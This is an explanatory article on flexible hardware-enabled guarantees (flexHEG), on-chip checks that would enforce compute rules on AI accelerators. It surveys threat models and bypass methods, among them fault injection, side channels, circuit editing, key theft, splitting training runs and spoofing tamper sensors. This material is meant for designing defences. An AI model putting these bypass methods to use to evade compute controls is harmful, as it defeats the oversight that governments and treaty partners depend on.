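# The requirement that checks on AI chips cannot be bypassed without destroying the chip

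## What the requirement says

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed safeguard for the chips that train and run large AI models. A small processor beside each chip would check whether a computation complies with agreed rules and block it if it does not, while a protective casing would keep the chip's owner from interfering with the check. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (version 1.2, August 2024) sets two conditions for such a system. One, the strict requirement, is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check ...", unless the attempt leaves the device permanently inoperable. Commercial chips are not usually designed to meet that standard. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, designers of existing products do not typically plan for a well-funded attacker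 who has physical access to the hardware.

The memo has no byline. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out the same proposal at greater length that month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) later credited Dalrymple with the original concept in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The memo is for funders, who may reuse its wording in their own funding calls, and engineering teams, who are invited to send a one- or two-page expression of interest. Soon afterwards, the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a grant round of between $1 million and $4 million for work on flexHEG in its *Application Announcement* (2024).

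### Accelerators, rules and firmware

An accelerator is a chip built for the large parallel computations that train and run AI models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a market in which Nvidia designs most accelerators and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them. A single large model can use thousands of these chips, and Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3 on 16,000. The hardware is an attractive place to apply rules because few companies supply it and large models use so much of it.

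The memo lists rules that a check could enforce. One would cap the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. Another would require a valid licence, so that the accelerator ran computations above a certain size only while it held a signed, unexpired permission. Other rules would limit the size of training datasets, require evaluations during large training runs, and encrypt a trained model so that it could run only on other flexHEG devices.

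The check tests on the device whether a computation complies with the rules, and can block it if it doesn't. A guarantee processor, called the "secure processor" in the 2024 documents, carries out the check. This small auxiliary processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, reads the instructions and data that pass between them, and withholds what the rules forbid.

The check runs on firmware, the low-level code that operates a device's hardware, and many existing chips already protect such code. With secure boot, the manufacturer computes a short digest of the firmware and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key. At each start, it recomputes the digest, verifies the signature, and runs the code only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number in secure memory so that an owner cannot reinstall an older release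 with a known flaw. Both protections depend on a hardware root of trust, meaning keys and a first piece of code that sit in the silicon where later software cannot rewrite them. The chip can also use this root to sign statements about what software it has loaded, which outsiders can verify. According to CNAS, Apple uses such mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

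Secure boot stops attackers who can only supply files, but someone with physical access to the chip has more options. In the most common attack, according to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, which causes an unprotected chip to accept it. FlexHEG therefore adds a secure enclosure, a physical barrier around the accelerator and the guarantee processor that resists, records or reacts to tampering.

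### The wording, phrase by phrase

A bypass is any way of using the accelerator for computation that the check would have blocked. The word "including" makes physical tampering one route among several, so a software flaw or a stolen signing key would also breach the condition. Physical tampering merits separate mention because it may be harder to prevent. In the conference talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that defenders can win outright against software attacks, because a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA had shown between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can build software free of exploitable bugs. He added that much work remains on software, such as proving the correctness of Nvidia's drivers, but he thought securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attack was "less clearly possible".

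"Technically viable", the loosest phrase in the sentence, could mean possible at all or possible at a cost that an attacker would bear. The stricter reading, that no bypass should be possible at all, fits the memo's aim better. The memo wants all parties to have high confidence that nobody has "the technical option" of breaking the rules alone, and an expensive bypass would still give them that option. Petrie and colleagues distinguish the two senses in their 2024 report. Ideally, they write, circumvention would not be technically feasible even with physical access, but a "somewhat easier goal" is to make it too costly per device to be worthwhile. The Survival and Flourishing Fund settled for the easier goal where the attacker is a state.

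Even the stricter sense allows for a case that can be broken. Dalrymple grants that anyone can crush a machine or slice it open, and asks only that it "fail bricked", leaving the attacker with no usable computing power and no readable data.

The memo does not define "highly sophisticated" by tool, budget or length of time. Petrie and colleagues set the benchmark at tampering by state-level adversaries, which includes attacks by laboratories that can image a chip and alter its circuits with a focused ion beam. This benchmark has no upper limit, because it also covers attacks that a state has kept secret. Testers can show that a device withstands the attacks they know and have tried, but not these. The 2024 report's list of open research questions includes how to assess a finished flexHEG device in a way that outsiders can follow.

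A chip is meant to become "permanently inoperable" in response to tampering, not as a punishment for breaking a rule. Ordinary enforcement is meant to be reversible. When a licence expires, the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator until a new licence arrives. A lock is not enough against tampering, because the attacker has the intact chip and as much time as he needs. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a device that loses the key to its own firmware when attacked and so cannot start. Attackers who obtained a working copy of that firmware just once could revive every device they own, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Burnt-out circuits have no single fix that works on every device, unless someone finds a way to repair them in bulk.

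### One chip and its counter

One example is a rule that halts any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that Petrie and Aarne use for illustration. In their sketch, each session starts with a power cut that clears the accelerator's memory, and the guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The processor then counts the accelerator's operations and attaches to outgoing data a log of every chip that contributed and how much. The log lists each chip separately to avoid double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and another adds 1,000 and sends the result back, a single running total would count the first chip's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

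Suppose an owner whose training run is close to the ceiling opens the enclosure and resets the counter in memory to zero. If the accelerator carries on training, the strict requirement has failed. On the stricter reading, it has failed even if the owner ruined nine chips in learning how to reset the tenth. If the enclosure senses the intrusion and destroys the accelerator's arithmetic circuits before the probe reaches the counter, the requirement holds, even though the owner can then set the counter to any number. Whether a device that only erases its firmware meets the requirement depends on whether the owner can get a copy elsewhere. A seal that reveals the break-in to an inspector a month later does not meet the requirement, because the owner has had a month of forbidden training.

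An owner could also evade the check without tools, by stopping at the ceiling, saving the half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose holding back outside data for about three months unless an auditor has vouched for it. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through repeated restarts would then take at least 30 months. Such slow progress would still be a bypass if the rule sets a ceiling for each model, but not if it sets one for each run.

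### Why prevention and not penalties

The argument for such a strict standard starts from rivalry between governments. According to the memo, governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure one another that no credible effort would violate them. Without that assurance, each side's main concern remains who can release more powerful systems sooner. Law usually relies on penalties after the fact, but a penalty is of little use once a violation has caused a catastrophe. Petrie and colleagues add that a violation might destroy everyone else's ability to punish it. In their 2025 report, they write that deterrence may not work at all on terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment or on states strong enough to resist it.

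The memo presents this argument as conditional. Someone who expects the damage from violations to be recoverable has much less reason to require a guarantee this strong.

Privacy is another motive. If each device enforces the rules by itself, no authority needs to keep a register of chips, know where they are or send human inspectors. According to the memo, this could ease strategic worries between states. It also demands more of the hardware, because a device that nobody inspects has to deal with tampering by itself.

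### Changeable rules and the four layers

The memo's other condition is flexibility, which means that decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. The guarantee processor therefore has to be a general-purpose computer that receives new rules as firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the processor computes an update's digest, verifies each signature against a list of authorised parties, counts each signer once, and accepts the update only if at least *k* of the *n* parties have signed. Owners might ignore an update that tightens the rules, so Petrie and colleagues propose periodic licences that state a minimum firmware version. An accelerator would need a new licence perhaps every three months, and without one it would stop working until it received one.

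The strict requirement is harder to meet if the check can be updated. A circuit with one fixed limit gives an attacker little to work on, but an update channel is designed to change the check. Anyone who steals enough signing keys can use that channel to remove the rules from every device without physical access to any of them. Meeting the strict requirement therefore involves guarding keys in offices far from the data centre.

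The memo sketches four functional layers:

- The guarantee processor, in a securely assembled chassis, decides whether a computation complies, for example by analysing the planned sequence of operations before it starts.
- Compliance inputs supply the facts for that decision. They include an interlock through which all instructions must pass on their way to the accelerator, performance counters, a protected clock, authenticated messages from other guarantee processors and, optionally, the device's location.
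- Tamper detection and on-device enforcement combine sensors in the enclosure, such as a conductive mesh, with a mechanism that disables the chip for good.
- An offline power source keeps the rest working when the device has no external supply.

The strict requirement depends on the power source, because without one an attacker could unplug the device, wait for the sensors to lose power and then open the enclosure. Batteries or power during shipment could prevent this. The memo also mentions a fail-safe in which electricity holds back the destructive mechanism, so that a loss of power triggers it. None of the mechanisms was mature in 2024. The memo's colour code runs from 2 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and the target is 7.

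### What the condition does not cover

A footnote in the memo excludes from its scope the security of the assembly chain, which covers detecting and inspecting chip factories and tracing components in transit between them. This matters because an enclosure protects only what is already inside it. If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, a thief who diverts accelerators before assembly gets unrestricted hardware. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention a partial remedy, cryptographic pairing, which would prevent an accelerator from working without its specific guarantee processor. They believe random inspections and other measures could secure the supply chain, but do not argue the point in detail.

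The requirement also doesn't cover accelerators that never had a check. The regulatory uses listed in the memo assume that all high-performance accelerators have the mechanism, but a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without it, as Petrie and colleagues noted in 2025. They also note that a check cannot determine whether someone who uses a device to search software for vulnerabilities intends to repair or exploit them. Harmful use of the result is not a bypass if the rules allow the computation.

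### Verifying past use and limiting future use

Much of what flexHEG could do does not require permanently disabling the chip. In verification, a chip's owner proves to someone else what the chip has done. The guarantee processor signs a certificate, for instance that a given model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train, and the other party can trust the claim without seeing the model or the code. Enforcement prevents the chip from performing a forbidden computation, whatever its owner later decides. Existing security features in processors already support verification but not enforcement. Petrie and Aarne observe that these features can produce a trustworthy record of the software that ran, but that a developer remains free to run different software without guarantees.

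For verification, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, meaning one on which tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. Nobody could then tamper with many devices unnoticed. If the device also erases its signing key when someone opens it, the owner can't produce any more certificates, and their absence is a reason to investigate.

Neither a broken seal nor the loss of a signing key restrains an owner who has decided to break the rules openly, because the accelerator can still multiply matrices without the key. Such an owner is an overt adversary, while a covert adversary cheats only when the cheating is likely to stay hidden. A promise about future use is credible only if its maker cannot later remove the check by force. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects tampering and responds to it. The response must permanently disable the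 accelerator before the attacker can defeat the check or extract its keys.

The 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues follows this division. Tampering always wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs certificates, but destroying the accelerator is optional.

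## Who would attack the chip, and how

The type of attacker determines whether a device can just wipe its secrets or must also destroy the accelerator. Most chip security protects users from outsiders who want their data. A check on AI workloads makes the user a possible attacker, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The user also has the chip in his own building.

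Engineers have long sorted attackers by skill and money. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) quotes in full a classification that IBM published in 1991. Class I, "clever outsiders", are intelligent people with modest equipment who may know little about the system and look for existing weaknesses. Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training, good instruments and access to most of the system. Class III, "funded organisations", assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and may recruit insiders.

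The boundaries between the classes have since blurred. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that Class I attackers now rent Class III equipment, and that Class III has grown to include commercial competitors and university teams. For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question was whether the attacker had unsupervised access to the device. A service engineer could defeat the bank security modules of their day by disabling the alarm on one visit and taking the keys on the next, but banks didn't worry much because they kept the modules under observation. Nobody watches the owner of a data centre in this way, and the owner has thousands of chips to practise on.

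### Covert and overt attackers

IBM's classes don't cover whether the attacker minds getting caught, which is the difference between covert and overt adversaries. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from the CNAS report that adds a milder, "minimally adversarial" setting, in which attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. Petrie and Aarne place covert and overt adversaries in four scenarios.

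Under domestic oversight, the attacker is an AI company that wants to secretly evade its own country's rules. It either runs its own data centres or uses the accelerators remotely through a cloud provider. Petrie and Aarne expect it to tell only a few trusted employees, since anyone who knows might become a whistleblower. If inspectors make random visits, the company must make physical tampering very hard to see or limit it to a few accelerators that it can report as lost. It would do better with attacks that it can pass off as accidents, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or interpreting an ambiguous rule in its own favour. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests.

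In treaty verification, the attacker is a state that has agreed to limits but secretly breaks them. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, and intelligence services already do similar work. It may also have helped design or manufacture the verification hardware, which would let it plant weaknesses, such as an enclosure that fails against one particular laser attack. But random inspections, tamper-evident packaging and foreign intelligence limit how many devices it can tamper with.

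Treaty enforcement also has to deal with an overt adversary, a state that breaks its commitments openly, and the strict requirement is aimed at this attacker. It could employ thousands of experts and would not have to worry about inspectors. It wants the computing power itself, so it may have to defeat the check on thousands or millions of accelerators. It could keep trying until the hardware is no longer worth using, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years.

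In the last scenario, defence of AI systems, the chip's owner is again on the defender's side. The attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee who wants to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Compromising a single device could be enough, and the thief usually needs to stay hidden only until the weights are out.

### A billion-dollar project and three tiers

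In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) mainly considers a well-funded non-state group, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, that wants to unlock 10,000 or more accelerators. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 each, which must also pay for research and failed attempts. Unlike a company under inspection, the project hides its existence, and if its chips are stolen or smuggled, no inspector knows where to find them. A seal that records tampering therefore does little to restrain it.

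In Petrie's "ambitious" threat model, the attacker is a nation-state that has the chips and unlocks them openly. It may have helped make the chips, may know secret weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and may already own the tools for sophisticated physical attacks.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers into three tiers by the methods open to them:

- Commercial firms mostly use logical attacks. They modify poorly protected firmware, rearrange workloads to mislead the check, or exploit mistakes in the code that validates licences.
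- Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also measure a chip's emissions or disturb its voltage with equipment on the open market, though on selected chips and not on an industrial scale.
- Nation-states have failure-analysis laboratories, which chipmakers use to find out why a chip has failed, and can open a chip, probe it and alter its circuits.

Petrie's billion-dollar project matches the middle tier in ownership but not in scale, because it involves 10,000 chips. The project would have to turn attacks on selected chips into a production process or find a weakness that all its chips share.

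### Attacks on a running chip

Fault injection means disturbing a circuit so that it makes an error useful to the attacker. A chip's transistors respond at slightly different speeds. Anderson and Kuhn explain that a very brief change in voltage therefore affects only some of them, and the processor may carry out a wrong instruction. Such an error can defeat secure boot or make the chip accept an invalid licence. The attacker corrupts the chip's decision without reading a secret or moving a wire. A voltage attack requires access to the supply lines, and attackers in Ansari's middle tier can obtain the equipment. Laser light can cause similar errors but requires a clear path to the silicon. Designers can respond with circuits that detect the disturbance, checks at unpredictable moments, or many separate checks that would all have to fail together.

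An attacker can also interfere with the clock or power for longer, to deprive a defence of something it needs. A licence that expires after three months depends on a trustworthy clock, and a sensor depends on electricity. Some protective circuits need a high voltage to record that a licence has been used, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to cut off an external source of that voltage. A licensing scheme also needs fresh random numbers to tie each licence to a single request. If those numbers are predictable, the owner could use an old licence again. Anderson and Kuhn mention a smartcard whose random number generator produced almost all ones when the supply voltage dropped slightly.

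This kind of interference needs only the chip's external connections and can require very little equipment. It leaves the defence intact but unavailable when it is needed. Internal clocks, backup power and sensors for abnormal conditions all help, but sensitive sensors cause false alarms. In one family of smartcards, normal start-up set off the clock detector so often that the card's operating system stopped using the detector.

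Side-channel attacks take measurements without disturbing the chip. While a chip handles a secret key, its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and timing can vary with the key's value, and an attacker who records enough of this variation can work out the key. The attacker has to get close to the chip or its power supply but does not have to open the chip. According to Ansari, commercial tools are enough to attack small, weakly protected circuits. O'Gara and colleagues add that newer techniques based on machine learning defeat some established defences.

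An attack that extracts a secret key breaks the chip's confidentiality, and the damage depends on what the key does. With a device's signing key, the owner could forge reports about past computations. He could also load the key onto another chip, which would then answer location queries from an approved country while the original ran elsewhere. Neither would unlock an accelerator that refuses to compute. If the chip verifies licences with the authority's public key, as Petrie proposes, it stores no secret that would help the owner unlock it. Where a chip must hold secrets, designers try to make its timing and power use independent of them, and add shielding. Anderson describes an IBM security module with its shield inside the tamper-sensing membrane, so that an attacker could not cut a slot in the metal to use as an antenna.

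### Attacks on an opened chip

Microprobing reads signals from a chip's internal wires with very fine needles. Optical probing reads them with light, including infrared laser light that can pass through the silicon from the back of the chip. For both, the attacker must reach the bare chip and keep it working. The instruments are standard in semiconductor laboratories, and Anderson and Kuhn counted several hundred professionally equipped laboratories in 1996, some at universities. These attacks also breach confidentiality. Anderson writes that for widely used ciphers, observing a single bit position throughout the computation is enough to recover the key.

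Coatings that damage the silicon when removed make probing harder, and an enclosure that detects entry can erase the key before a probe reaches the chip. Designs for ordinary computing often exclude this class of attack. *BARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for monitors that protect AI hardware against malicious bit flips, excludes microprobing on the ground that it defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally.

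An attacker can change the circuit itself with a focused ion beam, which uses charged atoms to cut connections and deposit new ones. A successful edit could disconnect the check or permanently fix its output at "licence valid". The attacker needs access to the bare silicon, a map of the relevant circuits and a focused ion beam machine. These machines cost several million dollars in 1996, but even then attackers with little money could rent time on one. O'Gara and colleagues report that the machines are getting cheaper, as are the electron microscopes that attackers use to map the circuits.

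An edit permanently destroys the circuit's integrity, and a firmware update cannot restore a removed wire. The small scale of modern chips helps the defender. According to Petrie, AI accelerators have features finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and designers can hide the check among the 80 billion transistors of a chip like Nvidia's H100. But the limit on resolution may not hold for the best instruments, and a state is the attacker most likely to own those. Designers can also place the check's transistors right beside ones the accelerator needs, so that a slip of the beam ruins the chip, or repeat the check in thousands of small circuits across the chip.

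### Attacks between components and before delivery

Signals that leave the chip are easier to reach because they travel over circuit boards and cables. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to an accelerator breaks confidentiality by recovering a whole neural network from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard link to the host computer. An attacker could also break authenticity, the assurance that data comes from its stated source, by inserting his own signals. If a manufacturer adds the guarantee processor to an existing server, the processor may have to read the accelerator's memory through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could fake the answers.

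Encrypting and authenticating every message protects against both but requires extra hardware. Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme that needs less hardware, in which every block of data carries what looks like a signature, but only a secret, random selection of the signatures are real. The receiving device checks some of the real ones. An attacker can't tell which blocks are safe to alter but can still read the data, and a small change may go undetected.

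O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner could evade a limit on cluster size by splitting a training run between two supposedly separate clusters and compromising a few devices to act as a bridge. These devices would pass averaged gradients, the corrections that a model receives during training, between the clusters. The owner would not have to tamper with any other accelerator. Encryption alone would not stop this if the compromised devices held valid keys.

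A backdoor, also called a hardware Trojan, is a hidden weakness that someone adds during design, manufacture or packaging. The attacker needs access to design files or production lines, often through an insider, but may not need a laboratory once the backdoor is in place. Because the backdoor is already in the device when the enclosure is closed, the enclosure protects it along with everything else. *BARE-AI* acknowledges that a Trojan could be designed to bypass any monitor on the same chip. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks, because one backdoor can affect an entire production run.

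Audits and inspection are the usual defences. Petrie proposes examining the final design and then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in a hundred carried the backdoor, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of missing every altered chip. This estimate assumes that inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is the harder part. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the same complexity that hides the check from an attacker also hides a Trojan from an inspector.

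States might use backdoors to attack rivals' chips as well as to free their own from the checks. Petrie and Aarne consider whether one party to a treaty could sabotage another's accelerators, either by shutting them down on a signal or by introducing subtle errors, as the Stuxnet operation did. Petrie therefore requires that nobody be able to use the circuits that check licences to block legitimate work.

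### Bypasses without tampering

A thief who wants the authorising keys doesn't need an accelerator, only access to the machines that hold the keys or to a person who can use them. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign, keeping keys in certified security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips. People can undo such precautions. Anderson describes banks that split their master keys between departments, but whose managers gave both parts to the service engineer to save trouble.

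A mathematical advance could let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one, perhaps with a quantum computer, which would have the same effect as stealing it. Chips that use several different algorithms would limit the damage. An attacker could also try to destroy the keys, which would leave every chip that depends on them without licences. Keeping backups in several places guards against that, but it also gives attackers more copies to steal.

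Exploiting flaws in the rules requires no theft either. An owner might add pointless calculations so that a training run resembles another kind of work, or divide it into pieces that look harmless individually. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Such a disguise is a bypass if the check would have blocked the undisguised workload. An owner might also use only the parts of a chip that the check does not control.

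An attacker can also exploit firmware flaws through the device's ordinary inputs. An enclosure can't detect any of these attacks, because they don't involve touching it. The remedies are better rules, careful verification of code and the ability to issue corrections.

### One chip at a time, or all at once

The attacks also differ in how much work each additional chip takes. A fault or a circuit edit affects one chip, and the attacker must repeat it on the next. A stolen authorising key, a firmware flaw, a gap in the rules or a backdoor may open every chip of the same kind, which Anderson calls a "class break". A laboratory attack can also lead to a class break, for example when all chips hold the same secret and an attacker extracts it from one of them.

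Designers can limit class breaks by giving each chip its own secret and by varying the designs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building some important parts from reconfigurable logic, so that a method that defeats one version fails on others. They also think replacing hardware every two years or so would give some protection, provided each generation fixes the vulnerabilities of the last. However, an overt adversary can keep using the old chips.

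Researchers disagree about whether a state could repeat a physical attack across a whole fleet of chips. Ansari thinks editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible, even for highly capable attackers. Petrie and Aarne think a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the check, and that its reach would depend on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. For example, if each modification took one hour on one machine, 20 machines working around the clock would finish 10,000 chips in three weeks. At 1,000 hours per chip, they would need 57 years.

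The answer therefore depends on what the attacker has to change. Workers can modify circuit boards on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The same approach would suit disconnecting a separate guarantee processor at the board, but not making thousands of precise edits inside each chip. Failed attempts also increase the number of chips an attacker needs. If half of all attempts destroy the chip, an attacker who wants 10,000 working accelerators must start with about 20,000.

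The table below pairs each attacker with each class of attack. Its entries draw on Petrie and on Aarne, Petrie and Ansari where those sources discuss the pairing, and are otherwise inferred from the attacker's aims and resources.

| Attack class | Company evading domestic rules (covert) | Clandestine $1 billion project (covert) | State cheating on a treaty (covert) | State breaking a treaty (overt) | Thief of model weights |
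|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | A few chips | Feasible, but must work on 10,000 | A few chips between inspections | Whole fleet, if reliable | One chip may be enough |
| Clock or power interference | A few chips | Whole stock, if simple to repeat | A few chips between inspections | Whole fleet, if simple to repeat | Possible aid to another attack |
| Side-channel measurement | To forge reports | Useful only if a secret unlocks chips | To forge reports | Useful only if a secret unlocks chips | To read keys from one chip |
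| Microprobing and optical probing | Unlikely, because it leaves traces | On a few chips, to find a shared weakness | On chips reported as lost | On as many specimens as needed | One chip, with laboratory access |
| Circuit editing | Unlikely | Costly to repeat 10,000 times | A few chips | Depends on edits per chip | One chip, with laboratory access |
| Interception between components | A few devices bridging clusters | To fake signals to the check | A few devices bridging clusters | To fake signals across the fleet | One unencrypted link may be enough |
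| Backdoor in design or manufacture | Unlikely | Needs an insider at a supplier | Serious threat, if the state helps make the chips | Serious threat, if already in place | Mainly a threat from states |
| Theft of authorising keys | Hard to explain if discovered | Opens every chip under those keys | Useful while the theft stays secret | Opens every chip under those keys | Could load firmware that leaks data |
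| Flaw in rules or firmware | Most attractive, because deniable | Opens all chips with the flaw | Attractive, because deniable | Opens all chips with the flaw | Firmware flaws only |

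## The case for a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip

Fault injection, probing, circuit editing and tapping the wires between components all require the attacker to get close to the hardware, which a sealed enclosure is meant to prevent. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes the benefit for a circuit board wrapped in protective foil. The processors and memory on the board may not withstand a laser or a probe on their own, but the attacker has to defeat the foil before using either. Designers can then concentrate on one barrier instead of hardening every component against every attack.

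A barrier only delays an overt adversary, who can keep cutting until he gets through. To meet the strict requirement, the device must also detect the intrusion, distinguish it from a false alarm, and destroy the accelerator before the attacker can interfere. He then has no computing power to misuse, even if no inspector ever visits. Petrie and colleagues chose this design in 2024 partly because it could work where inspections and conventional enforcement are not feasible.

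The enclosure does not protect against stolen signing keys, firmware flaws or backdoors, so even a perfect one would meet only the physical part of the requirement.

### Sensing the intrusion

The established method is a mesh, a thin sheet of conductors packed so closely that a drill can hardly pass without hitting one. A circuit inside the enclosure measures their electrical resistance. Cutting a conductor raises the resistance and bridging two lowers it, and either change can set off the alarm.

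A mesh can also measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge, which depends on their exact shape and spacing. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope about 0.3 millimetres thick that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, separated by an insulator. The tracks and gaps are each 100 micrometres wide, and a 300-micrometre drill destroys two electrodes. A much finer tool might pass between the tracks, so their spacing limits what the mesh can detect.

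Heat complicates the measurement. In the covers that Garb and colleagues analysed, manufacturing differences gave the readings a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads, and electrical noise added only 1.7. Warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted some readings by about 20 femtofarads, even after a correction for changes common to a whole group. An accelerator's temperature changes with its workload, so the device has to distinguish those shifts from an attack.

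A mesh must surround whatever it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) uses radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits to another, and the signal takes many paths as it bounces off walls and components. Any object that enters the case alters some of those paths. A monitor compares each reading with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact.

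The researchers tested the system by having a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. They then used a working server, with its fans running and its processors alternating between idle and full load for ten days. With the alarm threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, the radio detected a 1-millimetre needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Transceivers costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

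Those 117 positions were the favourable ones among the 170 the robot could reach. The researchers left out the rest, most of which the antennas barely covered. Detection was also weak close to the walls of the case. Staat and colleagues add that an attacker might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less than solid metal.

They also assumed that no attacker could predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, dropped that assumption. An attacker could build a copy of the server, measure the effect of a needle, and transmit a signal that cancels that effect. Their remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which can invert the wave it reflects. The monitor changes the panel's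 settings at random and keeps a reference reading for each one, so the attacker does not know which signal to send.

The panel also lets the monitor use a narrower band of frequencies, which makes compliance with radio regulations easier, but narrower bands miss more needles. With one fixed setting, cutting the band from 7 gigahertz to 20 megahertz raised the share of undetected needles from zero to 77%. Trying 50 random settings at the same frequency reduced that share to between 36% and 70%. A narrow-band radio would therefore need carefully chosen settings, and even then it is better suited to backing up a mesh than replacing one.

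Some attacks leave the enclosure intact, such as shining a laser through a gap or sending a disturbance along the power cable. Petrie and Aarne propose adding sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Temperature matters because an attacker could chill the device to disable its sensors or to make its memory keep data after a power cut.

### Covers that generate a key

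A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns the irregularities of the cover into a secret key. No two covers have exactly the same capacitances. At each start, the device measures the cover, corrects small errors and computes the key, so it doesn't need to store it. It then uses the key to decrypt its other secrets. A hole in the cover changes the measurements, so the device computes the wrong key. Garb and colleagues report that a 300-micrometre hole removes 80 bits of randomness, while the whole envelope has at most about 560 bits.

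Maringer and Hiller want an intact device to compute the wrong key less than once in a million starts, or even once in a billion, despite ageing, humidity and heat. This requires error correction, but a code that corrects errors caused by heat may also correct those caused by a drill. Garb and colleagues designed a code for this problem. In simulation, it recovered a 306-bit secret from an intact cover, but an attacker who had damaged the cover still faced a problem about as hard as guessing a 100-bit key.

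Maringer and Hiller calculated that, in principle, a cover needs at least 459 measuring cells for 128-bit security in one practical scenario. The covers that Garb and colleagues studied had 128. Maringer and Hiller also proved that one existing implementation must either leak information about the key or be insecure in some other way. PUF covers work in the laboratory, but their designers are still determining how large the covers must be.

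### Deciding that it is an attack

Every measurement differs slightly from the reference. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues write the reading at time *t* as a sum, here slightly simplified:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(reference) + Δ*H*(environment) + Δ*H*(attack) + noise

The device raises the alarm when the distance between *H*(*t*) and the reference exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than any distance that heat, vibration and noise produce in normal use, but lower than the smallest distance a useful attack would produce. If the distances from normal use and from attacks overlap, the designer has to accept some missed attacks or some false alarms, and each false alarm would destroy a working accelerator. In the server experiment by Staat and colleagues, the two ranges still overlapped slightly at times, even after the monitor had identified and excluded the least stable frequencies.

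The decision to destroy the chip should not depend on the guarantee processor, because that processor accepts updates from outside. In the 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues, the circuits that detect and respond to tampering are self-contained, so nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. This separation also prevents an attacker from using a firmware flaw to disable tamper detection.

A single decision circuit would still be an obvious target. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. More sensors would also cause more false alarms. If each of 20 sensors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, the device's chance would be about 1 in 500. Requiring two sensors to trigger together would reduce that figure, but the device would then not respond to an intrusion that only one sensor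 detects.

### Destroying the accelerator

The simplest method uses capacitors, which store charge while the device runs normally and, when an alarm is triggered, release it into the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy its circuits. This requires ordinary extra parts around the chip but no change to the chip itself, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for retrofitting. It is uncertain where the damage would fall. A surge that burned out only the chip's power inputs might leave most of its arithmetic circuits intact, and a skilled repairer might then restore the chip. Petrie and Aarne present the method as a design option and report no trial of it on an accelerator.

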